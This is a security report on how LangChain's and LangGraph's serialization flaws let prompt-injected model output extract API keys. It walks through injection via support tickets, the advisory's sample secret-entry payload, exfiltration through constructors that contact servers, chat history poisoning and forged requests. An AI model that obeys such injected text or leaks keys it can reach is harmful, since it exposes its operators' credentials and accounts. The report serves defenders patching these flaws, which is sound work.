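# Secret and API key leakage through output handling in LLM application frameworks

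## Why do LLM application frameworks hold API keys, and how can model output reach them?

An LLM application framework is a library or platform that connects a large language model (LLM) to prompts, tools, memory, data stores and logs. LangChain, an open source framework for Python and JavaScript, is among the most widely used. In December 2025 the security company Cyata (2025) cited about 98 million downloads in a single month, including automated installs. These frameworks nearly always need secrets, which are values that grant access to a service, such as passwords, tokens or API keys. A program sends an API key with each request to identify which account to charge and what to permit. The service usually does not check who is using the key, so a stranger who obtains it can run up a bill, read a database or send mail in the owner's name, within the key's limits.

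Output handling is everything an application does with a model's response, including the response's metadata and tool calls. Frameworks parse responses, store them, act on them and display them, usually in the same process that holds the keys. An attacker who can influence the response may therefore be able to cause one of those steps to expose a key. Web developers have known about most of the underlying programming errors for decades. The errors recur here because the dangerous data comes from the model, which many developers regard as part of their own system.

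### From a single model call to a chatbot

In a basic model call, a program sends a prompt and an API key to a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic and receives text back. The examples in *Models*, a page of LangChain's documentation, do this in a few lines of code that put the key in a variable, create a model object, and send it a question.

Suppose a customer asks an online shop's support chatbot where her parcel is and whether she can still return it. The program first searches the shop's help pages and old support tickets and pastes the best matches into the prompt. The model then outputs a request to call a tool, in this case a function that looks up an order. The framework runs the function, sends the result back to the model, and streams the model's answer to the customer's browser a few words at a time. Meanwhile, a logging component saves a trace, which is a record of the run's inputs,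 outputs and steps, so that the developers can later find out why the chatbot gave a particular answer.

LangChain supplies ready-made parts for this work and advertises a working agent (a program in which the model's output selects the next action) in under ten lines of code. This is convenient, but the shop's developer did not write the code that parses, stores and replays responses, and may not know that some of it runs.

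Each outside service requires its own credentials, so the chatbot's process holds four secrets, compared with one for the bare model call. They are a key for the model provider, a key for the hosted store of searchable documents, a password for the order system and a key for the tracing service. With LangSmith, LangChain's own tracing product, the developer sets one variable to turn tracing on and supplies an API key.

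### Where the keys sit

Applications usually keep these credentials in environment variables, which are named values available to a running process. LangChain's examples for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all do this, with names such as OPENAI_API_KEY. This helps keep keys out of the source code, since the program can read them at startup. But any code in the process can read these variables by name, so access to the order system's password isn't limited to the order-lookup function.

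A developer can also pass the key as a constructor argument, a value that a program passes to an object when creating it. LangChain's model classes accept one named "api_key". The object then holds the key in memory, and any code that prints, copies or stores the object has to leave the key out. LangChain's base class for storable objects has a field that maps argument names to secret identifiers, so that a stored copy can contain the identifier instead of the key. A third place to keep keys is a configuration file, which the program loads at startup. Any function that can read files from the same disk can usually read this file too.

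Some developers also make the mistake of putting keys in prompts. In *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026) advise treating a prompt as configuration that outsiders may recover.

### The path of one response

The customer sees a sentence or two of text, but inside the framework the model's reply is a larger object. LangChain's *AIMessage* reference page lists its fields: the content, the tool calls, the token usage, and two dictionaries, "response metadata" and "additional_kwargs", the second of which is reserved for any extra data that comes with the message.

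A parser fills these fields. When the response contains a request for an order lookup, the parser extracts the tool name and arguments, and it puts malformed requests in a separate list. A developer can also require structured output, which is a response that fits a declared format. LangChain can check the format automatically if the developer declares it with Pydantic, a Python validation library. With the two alternatives, the developer has to write the check. Even a strict check mostly covers the response's structure, so if the format calls for a string, a malicious string will pass unless the developer has added a rule about its contents.

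The next component is the serializer, which turns program objects into storable data (serialization) and rebuilds objects from that data (deserialization). The chatbot needs both to remember a conversation between visits, and some ways of streaming and caching use them internally. Deserialization is easier to get wrong because the loader has to work out from the data alone which parts are plain values and which describe objects it should create. A flaw in how LangChain made this distinction, which its maintainers disclosed in December 2025, let attackers use model output to extract environment variables.

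According to LangChain's documentation, the model's response contains only a request to run the tool. The developer's code or the framework's agent loop then runs the tool with the arguments that the model generated. The tool is an ordinary function, and in the chatbot it logs in to the order system with a real password. By LangChain's own account, its early agents already had models write tool calls as JSON, a common text format for structured data, which the framework parsed to determine what to run.

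The last two stops are the log and the screen. The log receives a copy of nearly everything, including the passages from old tickets and the result of the lookup, and that copy often goes to another company's server. The screen receives the answer. If the browser displays formatted text, it will turn parts of the answer into links and images, and it may fetch an image from whatever address the text gives.

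### Why every part of the response is untrusted

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. The attacker can type it directly into the chat. In an indirect prompt injection, as Hashemi Natanzi and Tang define it, the instructions sit in outside content such as a document, a web page, an email or a tool result, and the application brings them into the prompt. The shop's chatbot is open to both. An attacker could file a support ticket with instructions buried in it, without ever using the chat. When another customer asks a similar question weeks later, the search retrieves the ticket, and the model reads the attacker's instructions alongside the shop's own.

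Injection does not always succeed, and developers have made it harder. But whether it succeeded cannot be determined from the response, so a program must handle every response as if an attacker may have chosen part of it. Developers accept this more readily about the visible text than about the rest of the response.

Injected text can influence tool arguments because the model produces them just as it produces prose. If the text can make the chatbot recommend a rival shop, it can also make the chatbot look up a different order number, or put something that is not a number in the order number field. The risk is less obvious with metadata, which looks like the provider's bookkeeping. Some of it is, such as token counts, which an attacker gains little from influencing. But LangChain's *AIMessage* gives an example in which "additional_kwargs" can hold tool calls as the provider encoded them,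 and the model wrote the arguments in those calls. The framework then passes the dictionary along as one piece, with no label to show later code which entries the provider computed and which the model wrote.

LangChain's security advisory on the serializer flaw, reproduced in Corgea's *LangChain serialization injection vulnerability enables secret extraction in dumps/loads APIs*, names the fields "additional_kwargs" and "response_metadata" as the most common route of attack. The advisory describes a route into the code and does not count real intrusions. Cyata, whose researcher reported the flaw, recommends treating both fields as untrusted, along with tool outputs, retrieved documents and message history. Cyata sells products for securing AI agents and has an interest in the problem looking large, but the maintainers' advisory supports it on this point.

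### The OWASP category

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a community that publishes ranked lists of software risks, classifies this kind of failure as *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling*. It defines the category as insufficient validation, sanitization and handling of a model's output before it passes to other components. Because a prompt can control the output, OWASP compares the result to giving users indirect access to additional functionality. Its examples include output that goes straight into a system shell, output that a browser runs as JavaScript, and model-written database queries that a program executes unchanged. OWASP first recommends treating the model as any other user and validating what it sends to backend functions. For the shop, this means the order-lookup function should check an order number from the model as strictly as one from a web form, and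 also check that the order belongs to the customer who is asking.

The label "LLM05" is now out of date. OWASP first listed the category as *LLM02*, "Insecure Output Handling", and renumbered it LLM05 in the 2025 edition. The current edition, released on August 3, 2026, lists it as LLM10 and uses LLM05 for data and model poisoning (OWASP, 2026), so citations of the number should include the year.

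Improper output handling fell from fifth place to tenth in the OWASP LLM Top 10, but its rank is a poor guide to how often keys escape by this route. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security vendor's summary, a vote among practitioners supplied three-quarters of the ranking's weight. The rest came from 7,714 incidents in public vulnerability databases, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. Invicti attributes the fall to the growing urgency of the other entries, and notes that this category became broader. It now includes terminals that interpret control codes in a model's output and display software that automatically fetches outside resources named there. A stolen key also counts as Sensitive Information Disclosure, which ranks second, whatever mechanism released it. MITRE's *CWE-1426*, the entry for improper validation of AI output in a standard catalogue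 of software weaknesses, further blurs classification by telling analysts to check whether the root cause is really a better-known weakness.

### Three conditions for a leak

A key leaks through output handling only when three things are true at once:

1. A key is within reach of the process that handles the response.
2. Some step gives untrusted output a special meaning, for instance as a program object, a command or a web address.
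3. A channel carries the key, or something that reveals it, back to the attacker.

The shop's chatbot meets the first condition as soon as it starts, because its process has four secrets in its environment. LangChain's *Security policy* advises developers to assume that any credentials may be used in any way their permissions allow, which is the right assumption here. Most of the bugs are in the second condition, which involves what security engineers call a sink, a point in the code where untrusted data can have a harmful effect. The chatbot's loader, tool and browser could each be one. The third condition is easy to underestimate because the chat reply is only one channel. A request from the shop's server to an address the attacker chooses also works, as does a log the attacker can read. Removing any one of the three conditions stops the leak, but in practice a developer can seldom be certain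 of having removed one completely.

Willison (2026) uses the phrase "lethal trifecta" for a closely related combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out. He warns about a model that can read the private data and that an attacker persuades to pass it on. A framework, however, can leak a key that the model has never seen, because the framework's own code fetches the key when the model produces output of a certain form. Training a model to refuse requests for secrets does little to prevent this, because the model may not recognize that its output involves a secret.

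API keys also leak in two ways that don't involve output handling. Developers commit them to public code. *Practical Secrets Extraction Against Black-Box LLMs* (Zhao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2019 study that found exposed credentials in more than 100,000 GitHub repositories. Models can also memorize keys from their training data and repeat them later. Such a key usually belongs to a third party, and the application that receives it may have no flaw.

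### How to read a CVE number and a severity score

Public discussion of these flaws relies on CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) identifiers. Each identifier contains a year and a serial number, as in CVE-2025-68664, which refers to LangChain's serializer flaw. Maintainers, scanning tools and users can all use the same identifier for a flaw, but it doesn't indicate how severe the flaw is.

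Most vulnerability databases rate severity with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which calculates a number from 0 to 10 from a short set of answers, including whether an attacker can strike over a network, whether the attack requires an account or a victim's cooperation, and how much confidentiality is at stake. GitLab's *CVE-2025-68664* (2025) lists the LangChain flaw at 9.3, which counts as critical. NVD's *CVE-2025-68664*, the entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, differs only on scope, which is whether the damage can spread from the flawed component to something under separate control. GitLab answers yes and the NVD answers no, which lowers the standard formula's result to 8.2, or high. Yes seems the better answer for a flaw that exposes keys to other companies' services. Both scores describe the flaw in general and are the same for a test server with one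 expired key as for a chatbot with the password to every customer's order, so a team still has to check what its own process holds.

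## How did model output make LangChain reveal environment variables?

LangChain saves its objects as text and rebuilds them later, using a reserved key, "lc", to mark which parts of the text describe objects. CVE-2025-68664 arose because the code that saved data did not check whether ordinary data contained this key. If an attacker got a dictionary (a set of named values) with the key into a model's response, LangChain would treat it as a saved object when it reloaded the response. One kind of marked dictionary makes LangChain look up an environment variable, so the attacker could name a variable and LangChain would insert its value into the data.

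The flaw was in langchain-core, the Python package that the rest of LangChain depends on. The maintainers published their advisory on December 23, 2025, and fixed the flaw in versions 1.2.5 and 0.3.81.

### How LangChain saves an object

LangChain's storage format is JSON, which can hold text, numbers, lists and dictionaries but not a Python object. LangChain therefore saves a description from which it can build the object again. In LangChain OpenTutorial's *Model Serialization*, the saved form of an OpenAI model object looks roughly like this, with some settings left out:

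```
{"lc": 1, "type": "constructor",
 "id": ["langchain", "chat_models", "openai", "ChatOpenAI"],
 "kwargs": {
   "openai_api_key": {"lc": 1, "type": "secret", "id": ["OPENAI_API_KEY"]},
   "temperature": 0.7}}
```

The outer dictionary has the type "constructor", so the loader creates an object using the class in "id" and the arguments in "kwargs". The inner dictionary has the type "secret" and replaces the API key, but contains only the name of an environment variable. The temperature setting has no marker, so the loader returns it unchanged. LangChain also has a placeholder, "not_implemented", for objects it cannot save.

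The secret entry lets a developer save a configured model to a file and share it without sharing the key. Whoever loads the file supplies their own key. The loader looks for the secret's name first in "secrets_map", a dictionary the developer can pass in, and then in the environment. Before the patch, it searched the environment unless the developer turned that off.

In LangChain's source code before the patch, if a dictionary had "lc" set to 1, the type "secret" and an "id", the loader replaced it with the value of the environment variable named in the "id". The loader did not check which program had written the dictionary or whether the variable had anything to do with LangChain, so it would fetch the shop's order system password just as easily as its OpenAI key. The attacker had to name the variable, but this was easy for common services because many developers copy the names from the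 documentation, and a wrong guess only returned an empty value.

### The missing escape

Any format with a special marker needs a way to handle ordinary data that contains the marker, which programmers call escaping. For example, commas divide the columns in a spreadsheet saved as comma-separated text, so the software puts quotation marks around any cell that contains a comma.

LangChain has two functions for saving data. According to LangChain's *dump*, dumps() returns a JSON string and dumpd() returns a dictionary. Neither function escaped ordinary dictionaries that contained the key "lc", although both needed to, because a customer's message or a document's metadata can contain any key. They copied such a dictionary into the output unchanged, so the loader could not distinguish it from an entry that LangChain had written.

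Developers generally know not to load files from untrusted sources, but the dangerous data was in output the application wrote itself, which a developer would reasonably trust. The advisory lists this first among the factors that made the flaw severe.

A researcher at Cyata found the flaw by working backwards from the loader. According to Cyata, the researcher first established that anyone who controlled the loader's input could extract environment variables, then kept reading the code in the hope of finding something worse. The flaw was in the saving functions, where a line of code had been missing for two and a half years. It was hard to see because none of the existing lines were wrong.

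The researcher reported the flaw on December 4, 2025, through Huntr, a platform that pays for bug reports, and the maintainers acknowledged it the next day. According to the CVE record, GitHub reserved the number on December 22 and published the entry on December 23, a day before the date in Cyata's timeline. The advisory also credits two other researchers, whose findings led the maintainers to tighten the loader's settings in the same release.

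### The advisory's example, step by step

The advisory demonstrates the flaw with a made-up key, "sk-secret-key-12345", which the example stores in the environment variable OPENAI_API_KEY. The attacker's contribution is a dictionary with a secret entry in a field called "user_data". These are the three stages:

```
Attacker's data:  {"user_data": {"lc": 1, "type": "secret", "id": ["OPENAI_API_KEY"]}}
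After dumps():    {"user_data": {"lc": 1, "type": "secret", "id": ["OPENAI_API_KEY"]}}
After loads():    {"user_data": "sk-secret-key-12345"}
```

The first two lines look identical because of the bug. The second line is JSON text in which dumps() should have marked the inner dictionary as ordinary data. Because it didn't, loads() treats the dictionary as a genuine secret entry and replaces it with the key. The attacker supplied only the variable's name.

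The advisory's example code would not demonstrate the leak as printed. It saves the data with dumps(), which returns a string, and then passes that string to load(). But LangChain's *load* specifies loads() for JSON strings, and load() takes data that has already been parsed. In the pre-patch source code, load() looks inside dictionaries and lists and returns anything else unchanged, so the example would get its string back and fail on the next line, which tries to look up "user_data" in it. LangChain's current reference for the function pairs load() with dumpd(). Either dumps() with loads() or dumpd() with load() would have demonstrated the leak.

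The flaw is clear from the source code despite this slip. But a team that copies the example into a test on an old version will see an error instead of the key, and could wrongly conclude that the version is safe.

### From an injected prompt to a dictionary

In the example, the attacker's dictionary is already in the program. An attacker who writes to a chatbot can supply only text, and the loader acts on dictionaries but not on strings. If a chat reply contains the exact text of a secret entry, the loader returns the reply unchanged. Some component has to turn the model's text into a dictionary before the loader will act on it.

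This is most likely to happen in tool calls. The model writes a tool's arguments as text, and the framework parses them into a dictionary to call the function. If hidden instructions in a support ticket can influence those arguments, they may be able to change their structure as well as their values. Checking that the order lookup receives only one order number would prevent this for that tool, but other parts of the framework may already have copied the raw arguments elsewhere.

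The advisory gives two fields as the usual route, "additional_kwargs" and "response_metadata". Tool calls can also reach the loader through "additional_kwargs", because LangChain lets that field hold them in the provider's own encoding. Some providers send tool arguments as structured data and others as a single string, so the exposure through this field probably varies by provider. The route through "response_metadata" is less clear, because the advisory gives no example of how a prompt would get a dictionary into it. The OpenAI example in LangChain's *Response metadata* contains token counts and the reason that the response ended, neither of which the model writes.

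Neither the maintainers nor Cyata reports how often an injected prompt gets a real model to put a dictionary of the right form into these fields, and Cyata withheld its exploit to give security teams time to patch. The evidence that a model will do this is therefore weaker than the evidence for the second half of the attack, which anyone can follow in the source code.

### How streaming, history and caches complete the round trip

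A dictionary with the marker key has no effect until a program loads it. Many developers never call dumps() or loads() themselves, but several ordinary LangChain features called these functions automatically.

Streaming is the best-documented way this happened. An application can call astream_log() to follow what each component is doing, and LangChain sends the updates as a series of changes to a record of the run. When a component finishes, LangChain calls load() on its outputs before adding them to the record. According to a comment in the source code, this is "to undo the dumpd" that some components had already applied. The call sets no restrictions of its own, so before the patch it searched the environment by default. Both dumpd and load() can run in memory during a single response, without a saved file.

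Another streaming function, astream_events(), came in two versions, and only version 1 had the flaw. LangChain's source code shows that version 1 runs on astream_log() and inherits its call to load(). Version 2 has its own event handler, which passes outputs along without saving and reloading them. LangChain's *Migrating to astream_events(..., version="v2")* describes the new version, which arrived with the 0.2 releases, as a rewrite for efficiency and more consistent output, so the developers do not seem to have had security in mind. Applications using version 2 avoided this route but could still be exposed through their message history.

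With message history or a cache, a response can do damage well after the model wrote it. RunnableWithMessageHistory, which adds earlier messages to each new prompt, also serialized data internally. A cache stores the model's answers to reuse when the same question comes up again. If customers share a cache, one customer's request may load a response written for another.

The advisory lists twelve affected flows, which fall into five groups:

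| What the application loads | Affected flows |
|---|---|
| Streamed output | astream_events() version 1; astream_log() |
| Data from the developer's own calls | dumps() or dumpd() on untrusted data, then load() or loads(); load() or loads() directly on untrusted data |
| Saved conversations and answers | RunnableWithMessageHistory; the caches in langchain-community |
| Saved documents | InMemoryVectorStore.load(); create_lc_store() or create_kv_docstore(); MultiVectorRetriever with byte stores |
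| Shared prompts and recorded runs | hub.pull, which fetches material from the LangChain Hub; StringRunEvaluatorChain; LangSmithRunChatLoader |

The access an attacker needs depends on the flow. In streaming and message history, LangChain both serializes and loads the data, so an attacker needs only to influence the model's response. With a prompt from the Hub or a file of saved documents, the attacker may be able to write the serialized data directly. Escaping in dumps() doesn't protect against this, because the data never passes through dumps(), so protection depends entirely on what the loader allows.

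### How the key gets out

After the loader inserts a key into the data, the key is still inside the application. The attacker needs a way to get it out, and Cyata describes two.

The application itself may return the value. If it loads an old message containing a key and adds the message to the model's context, the model can repeat the key in its reply. A streamed event that reaches the browser could also contain the key. An attacker chatting with the application would receive the key this way, but one who hid instructions in a support ticket would not, because the reply goes to another customer.

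The other channel works even if the attacker never sees any output. The loader creates objects as well as fetching secrets, and a few classes contact a server as soon as a program creates an object from them. Cyata found one such class among those the loader permits. By choosing its arguments, an attacker could make it send the value of an environment variable to their own server. Most permitted classes don't contact a server this way, and Cyata had to search LangChain's packages to find one that did, but it warns that there may be others.

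The loader restricted which classes it would create, but the advisory describes the restriction inaccurately. It names three trusted packages: langchain_core, langchain and langchain_community. LangChain's pre-patch source code lists fourteen, including partner packages for OpenAI, Anthropic and AWS. Cyata's account also mentions partner packages. According to the advisory, an attacker could create any object in the trusted packages whose class inherits from LangChain's Serializable base class. That was true of langchain_core and the partner packages, but for langchain and langchain_community the loader accepted only classes in a fixed table. Someone relying on the advisory could therefore overlook eleven packages, including those most likely to make network requests.

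### Whether an attacker could run code

An attacker might also have been able to run code on the server, which would be worse than stealing a key. LangChain's prompt templates can use Jinja2, a template language in which a developer writes text with placeholders for a program to fill in. Filling in a malicious Jinja2 template can execute Python code. The loader's list of accepted classes included LangChain's PromptTemplate, so an attacker could have the loader create such a template.

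Creating a template doesn't fill it in, however, so code would run this way only if the application then used the loaded template. Cyata suspected that code could also be run through loads() alone and asked other researchers for leads, but had not confirmed a way to do it.

Red Hat, which distributes open source software to businesses, states that remote attackers can use the flaw to execute arbitrary code, but does not mention the extra step. That claim does not fit Red Hat's own severity rating, which lists a low impact on integrity (whether an attacker can alter data) and none on availability (whether an attacker can stop the service). An attacker who can run code on a server can usually do both. Cyata's narrower account is the better guide, since Cyata looked specifically for code execution and would have had every reason to report it.

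### What the December patch changed

The patch added the missing escape. When dumps() or dumpd() finds an ordinary dictionary with an "lc" key, it now wraps the dictionary in another one with the key "\_\_lc_escaped\_\_". The attacker's data from the earlier example becomes:

```
{"user_data": {"__lc_escaped__": {"lc": 1, "type": "secret", "id": ["OPENAI_API_KEY"]}}}
```

The loader removes the wrapper and returns the contents as plain data, without looking up the variable. An attacker gains nothing by adding the wrapper in advance, because the loader treats those contents as plain data too. This fixed the reported bug, but in May 2026 the maintainers had to fix a flaw that let some entries avoid the escaping, according to GitLab.

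The maintainers also changed three of the loader's defaults:

- A new setting, "allowed_objects", is an allowlist of classes that the loader may create. The default, "core", covers classes from langchain_core. Developers can choose "all", which adds partner packages, or list the classes they need.
- The "secrets_from_env" setting is now off, so the loader no longer searches the environment for secrets.
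- A new setting, "init_validator", checks an object's arguments before the loader creates it. By default it refuses Jinja2 templates.

Turning off "secrets_from_env" does the most to protect keys because the loader then no longer fetches environment variables, even if an injected secret entry gets past the escaping. The loader can still return a key that the developer supplied in "secrets_map", so LangChain recommends including only the secrets that the saved object needs. The allowlist limits which classes the loader can create, but the constructors of permitted classes still run in full, including any network requests they make.

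These protections are defaults, and some developers have a reason to undo them. The advisory limits the default allowlist to langchain_core, yet it also says most users' code will work without changes and gives as examples OpenAI and Anthropic model objects, whose classes are in partner packages. According to LangChain's documentation, a program that reloads a saved OpenAI model would need to permit that class and supply the key, since the saved copy contains only a secret entry. A developer in a hurry might instead set the allowlist to "all" and turn "secrets_from_env" back on, which would restore most of the loader's old behavior and leave the escaping as the main defense. Permitting only the needed class and passing the key directly takes slightly more work and avoids the problem.

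### The JavaScript version

LangChain's JavaScript library had nearly the same flaw. The maintainers investigated it because of Cyata's report, and its advisory appeared less than 90 minutes after the Python one. According to GitHub's *LangChain serialization injection vulnerability enables secret extraction* (2025), the missing escape in CVE-2025-68665 was in the toJSON() method. JavaScript runs this method automatically whenever a program uses JSON.stringify(), the standard way to turn an object into text, so a developer could trigger the flaw without calling any LangChain function by name.

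The JavaScript loader creates only classes in its "import maps", which are lists of available code. These cover standard types such as messages and prompts, and developers can extend them. The maintainers considered this restriction sufficient and did not add an allowlist setting. The corresponding option for environment variables, "secretsFromEnv", had no stated default but behaved as if it were on.

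GitHub lists three affected uses, while the Python advisory lists twelve. An application is vulnerable if it serializes untrusted data and then loads it, or if it loads untrusted data directly. The third use is in LangGraph, LangChain's library for long-running agents, which saves an agent's state at checkpoints so that the agent can resume later. GitHub warns only that this process "may be affected".

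The fix adds the same escaping and turns "secretsFromEnv" off. The loader now stops with an error if it cannot find a secret. The maintainers also limited data nesting to 50 levels by default, because extreme nesting could crash the program. The fixed versions are 1.1.8 and 0.3.80 of @langchain/core, and 1.2.3 and 0.3.37 of the langchain package.

The JavaScript advisory's example passes a string to load(), which is correct in that library, but it builds the string from a plain JavaScript object and never uses the faulty toJSON() method. It therefore shows the danger of loading untrusted data with "secretsFromEnv" on, and the new escaping would not change its result. A developer who turns the option back on for untrusted data can expect the same leak in a patched version.

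### What the severity scores assume

GitHub and the NVD scored both flaws, and they disagree in opposite directions. GitHub gives the Python flaw the higher score of the two, and the NVD gives it to the JavaScript flaw. The ratings come from NVD's *FKIE_CVE-2025-68664* (2025) and NVD's *FKIE_CVE-2025-68665* (2025):

| Flaw | Rated by | Score | Can damage spread beyond the component? | Impact on integrity |
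|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-68664 (Python) | GitHub | 9.3, critical | Yes | Low |
| CVE-2025-68664 (Python) | NVD | 8.2, high | No | Low |
| CVE-2025-68665 (JavaScript) | GitHub | 8.6, high | Yes | None |
| CVE-2025-68665 (JavaScript) | NVD | 9.1, critical | No | High |

All four ratings give the flaw a high impact on confidentiality, which reflects the exposed keys. For the JavaScript flaw, GitHub and the NVD disagree about both scope and integrity. GitHub found no impact on integrity and the NVD found a high one, and the records do not explain the difference. It is also hard to see why the NVD rated this impact low in Python and high in JavaScript, since both advisories describe an attacker who can create permitted objects with chosen arguments, and the choice of classes is narrower in JavaScript. GitHub's ratings are less inconsistent, with a low impact in Python and none in JavaScript.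 The NVD's higher score for JavaScript, 9.1 compared with 8.2 for Python, is therefore a poor reason to patch a JavaScript application before a Python one.

All four ratings are based on an attack that can be carried out over a network without an account, special conditions or any action by a victim. This is fair for a public chatbot that streams its responses through version 1 of astream_events(), but much too pessimistic for an internal tool that processes only trusted documents and uses none of the twelve flows.

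The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added an assessment to both records on December 24, 2025. It noted that a proof of concept existed, that attackers could automate the attack, and that the technical impact was partial, meaning less than full control of the software. Its impact rating is closer to Cyata's findings than to Red Hat's statement.

NVD analysts added their lower score for the Python flaw on January 13, 2026, three weeks after the advisory, according to NVD's change log. A team deciding over the holidays how urgently to patch would have found only GitHub's score of 9.3 in the NVD record.

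## Did the first fixes hold?

The first fixes held only in part. The December 2025 patch to LangChain's serializer stopped the attack described in its advisory. But on May 8, 2026, the maintainers disclosed that some of LangChain's own features still passed untrusted data to the loader with the broadest allowlist, and that some crafted dictionaries could bypass the new escaping. The maintainers of LangGraph, LangChain's agent library, also had to fix unsafe loading of saved data four times between November 2025 and June 2026, although three of those flaws matter only if an attacker can already write to the application's storage.

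### What the December patch missed

The May flaw is CVE-2026-44843. The December patch had given load() a default allowlist, "core", which calling code could override. According to GitHub's *GHSA-PJWX-R37V-7724* (2026), three older features could call load() with the allowlist set to "all": RunnableWithMessageHistory, astream_log() and version 1 of astream_events(). The December advisory had already named all three as affected, so the maintainers knew these features could pass untrusted data to the loader.

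The new escaping did not make up for the broad allowlist, probably because escaping protects only data that has gone through dumps() or dumpd(), and these features could also load data that had not.

Even with "all", an attacker could create only the Python objects that LangChain knows how to save. These could still do some damage, and GitHub lists chat history poisoning first. An attacker submits a dictionary that describes an AIMessage, the loader turns it into a real message object, and RunnableWithMessageHistory stores it. In later turns, the model treats the attacker's text as its own earlier output. A forged SystemMessage could be worse, because developers use system messages for their own instructions.

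GitHub describes credential disclosure as possible if the attacker can reach a class that, when instantiated, reads credentials from the environment, creates a client or contacts a server. The December patch helped because it stopped the loader from looking up whatever variable an attacker named. But the setting it changed does not control what a class's own constructor reads.

OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2564* (2026), an entry in a database of open source vulnerabilities, rates the flaw 8.2, or high. Versions 0.3.85 and 1.3.3 fix it. The entry lists every earlier release as affected, including 0.3.81 and 1.2.5, which fixed the December flaw. A team that patched in December and did not update again would have remained exposed.

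### The four conditions for exposure

GitHub considers an application exposed only if all of these are true:

1. The application accepts untrusted structured data, such as JSON, from a user or a network request.
2. It does not check the data against a fixed format, or reduce it to one, before calling LangChain.
3. LangChain keeps the attacker's nested dictionaries or lists in a run's inputs or outputs.
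4. The application uses a feature that later loads this run data.

The shop's chatbot would not meet the second condition if its server converted every customer message to a plain string before calling LangChain. A service that forwards whole JSON requests to LangChain, as a general-purpose API might, could easily meet the first two conditions.

These conditions cover data that a user sends but omit dictionaries from a model's response, the most common route according to the December advisory. The loader treats both the same way. For example, a chatbot could reduce each customer message to a string, then stream a tool call whose arguments an injected prompt had influenced. It would not meet the second condition, so it would not count as exposed under this list, but its run data could still contain an attacker's dictionary. GitHub's record does not show this attack working, but the list is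 not enough to establish that a team using one of the three features is safe.

### How some dictionaries avoided the escaping

The December escaping has to skip LangChain's own secret entries so that the loader can recognize them later. Judging by its name and GitHub's description, _is_lc_secret identifies these entries. Some crafted dictionaries also passed this check, so the serializer left them unescaped and the loader could treat their contents as objects to create.

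LangChain documents a stricter rule that only dictionaries produced by its own to_json() method count as saved objects. A dictionary does not record which code produced it, so a check based on its form has to be exact, but LangChain's check was inexact.

This bypass is more relevant to model output than the rest of the May advisory. It affected the round trip from dumps() to loads(), the route the December patch was meant to close, and an application could be at risk without using any of the three old features. The remaining defenses were the loader's allowlist and the "secrets_from_env" setting, so an application that had kept the December defaults was much safer than one that had loosened them to get old code working.

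### Why LangChain deprecated three interfaces

LangChain deprecated the three features instead of keeping them with a narrower allowlist for each. Deprecation means that developers should stop using the features and that later versions may remove them. According to GitHub, the code was old, the documentation already directed developers to newer streaming and memory features, and the maintainers did not want to keep supporting broad loading while an application runs.

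There is probably a practical reason too. These features load whatever a developer's components produce, so a short allowlist would break some applications, and lengthening it to avoid that would leave few protected. Version 2 of astream_events() avoids this choice by never reloading its outputs, which is a better fix than guarding an unnecessary round trip.

Deprecation does not protect anyone who keeps using the old code. The maintainers had not deprecated the features before May, so many applications may still depend on them. The advisory does not specify which classes the old features can still load in version 1.3.3. Teams should therefore both upgrade and move to the newer features.

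### Saved data as "executable configuration"

In its documentation for load(), LangChain now tells developers much more bluntly to treat serialized data as "executable configuration rather than plain text". A saved model object can include a server address, request headers and a model name, all of which affect what the program does after loading the object.

If a saved chat model contains an address that an attacker chose, the loader keeps that address when it rebuilds the model, and the model's requests go to the attacker's server. This is called server-side request forgery, because the attacker causes someone else's server to make the request. If the class also reads its API key from the environment, the request could include the key. LangChain considers the forged request expected behavior and does not remove custom addresses.

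The documentation describes four choices for the "allowed_objects" setting:

| Setting | Classes it permits | LangChain's advice for untrusted data |
|---|---|---|
| An explicit list | Only those the developer names | Recommended, if the classes take no server address |
| "messages" | Chat messages | Safe |
| "core" (default) | Messages, documents, prompts and other core classes | Unsafe |
| "all" | Everything in LangChain's list, including partner models | Unsafe |

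"Safe" has a narrow meaning here, since the "messages" setting protects keys better than it protects conversations. Message classes run no logic of their own when a program creates them, so they should not read a key or contact a server. They can still contain forged text, which is the chat history problem that GitHub describes.

The entry for "core" is more surprising, since "core" was the restrictive new default in December. It is still the default and is marked "recommended" in an example on the same documentation page. That is reasonable advice for trusted files, but a developer who copies the example into code that handles customer data will get a setting described as unsafe earlier on the page. According to GitHub, future versions will require developers to specify which objects the loader may create.

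LangChain has a reasonable case for not blocking custom addresses. Many companies route model requests through their own servers, and the loader cannot distinguish such a server from an attacker's. But the advice "do not load untrusted data" helps only developers who know they are loading it. In both the December and May flaws, LangChain's own features could call the loader.

The maintainers likewise advise reviewing and auditing prompts as carefully as application code. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2555* (2026) reproduces this advice for CVE-2026-45134, a flaw in the LangSmith SDK and the langchain package.

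### What LangGraph could rebuild from a checkpoint

LangGraph saves a checkpoint of an agent's state after each step. Its default serializer, JsonPlusSerializer, normally uses msgpack, a compact binary format. It used to fall back to JSON when msgpack failed. In either format, the saved data could describe Python objects for the loader to rebuild.

The maintainers disclosed CVE-2025-64439 on November 5, 2025, seven weeks before the LangChain serializer flaw. As GitHub's *GHSA-WWQV-P2PP-99H5* (2025) explains, text with invalid Unicode characters could make msgpack fail and trigger the JSON fallback. In that mode, a dictionary with the marker key "lc" set to 2 specified what the loader should rebuild. The loader did not restrict this to LangGraph's own classes, so an attacker could make it call arbitrary Python functions. This gave the attacker far more power than the LangChain flaw did, enough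 to read every secret in the process.

The attacker could succeed without database access by getting the application to save the malicious data, since the application would later load the checkpoint itself. An agent's state usually includes model responses and tool results, so injected text might have supplied the data, although GitHub's demonstration uses user input. Version 3.0.0 of langgraph-checkpoint added an allowlist for objects in JSON data and deprecated saving in JSON mode.

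Within four months, a similar fallback turned up in LangGraph's cache, which can store the results of an agent's steps. When msgpack failed, the cache could fall back on pickle, a Python format that can run code when loaded. GCVE's *CVE-2026-27794* (2026) dates the disclosure to February 25 and notes that caching is off by default. An attacker also needed write access to the cache's storage, according to OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-27794* (2026). Version 4.0.0 of langgraph-checkpoint fixed the flaw.

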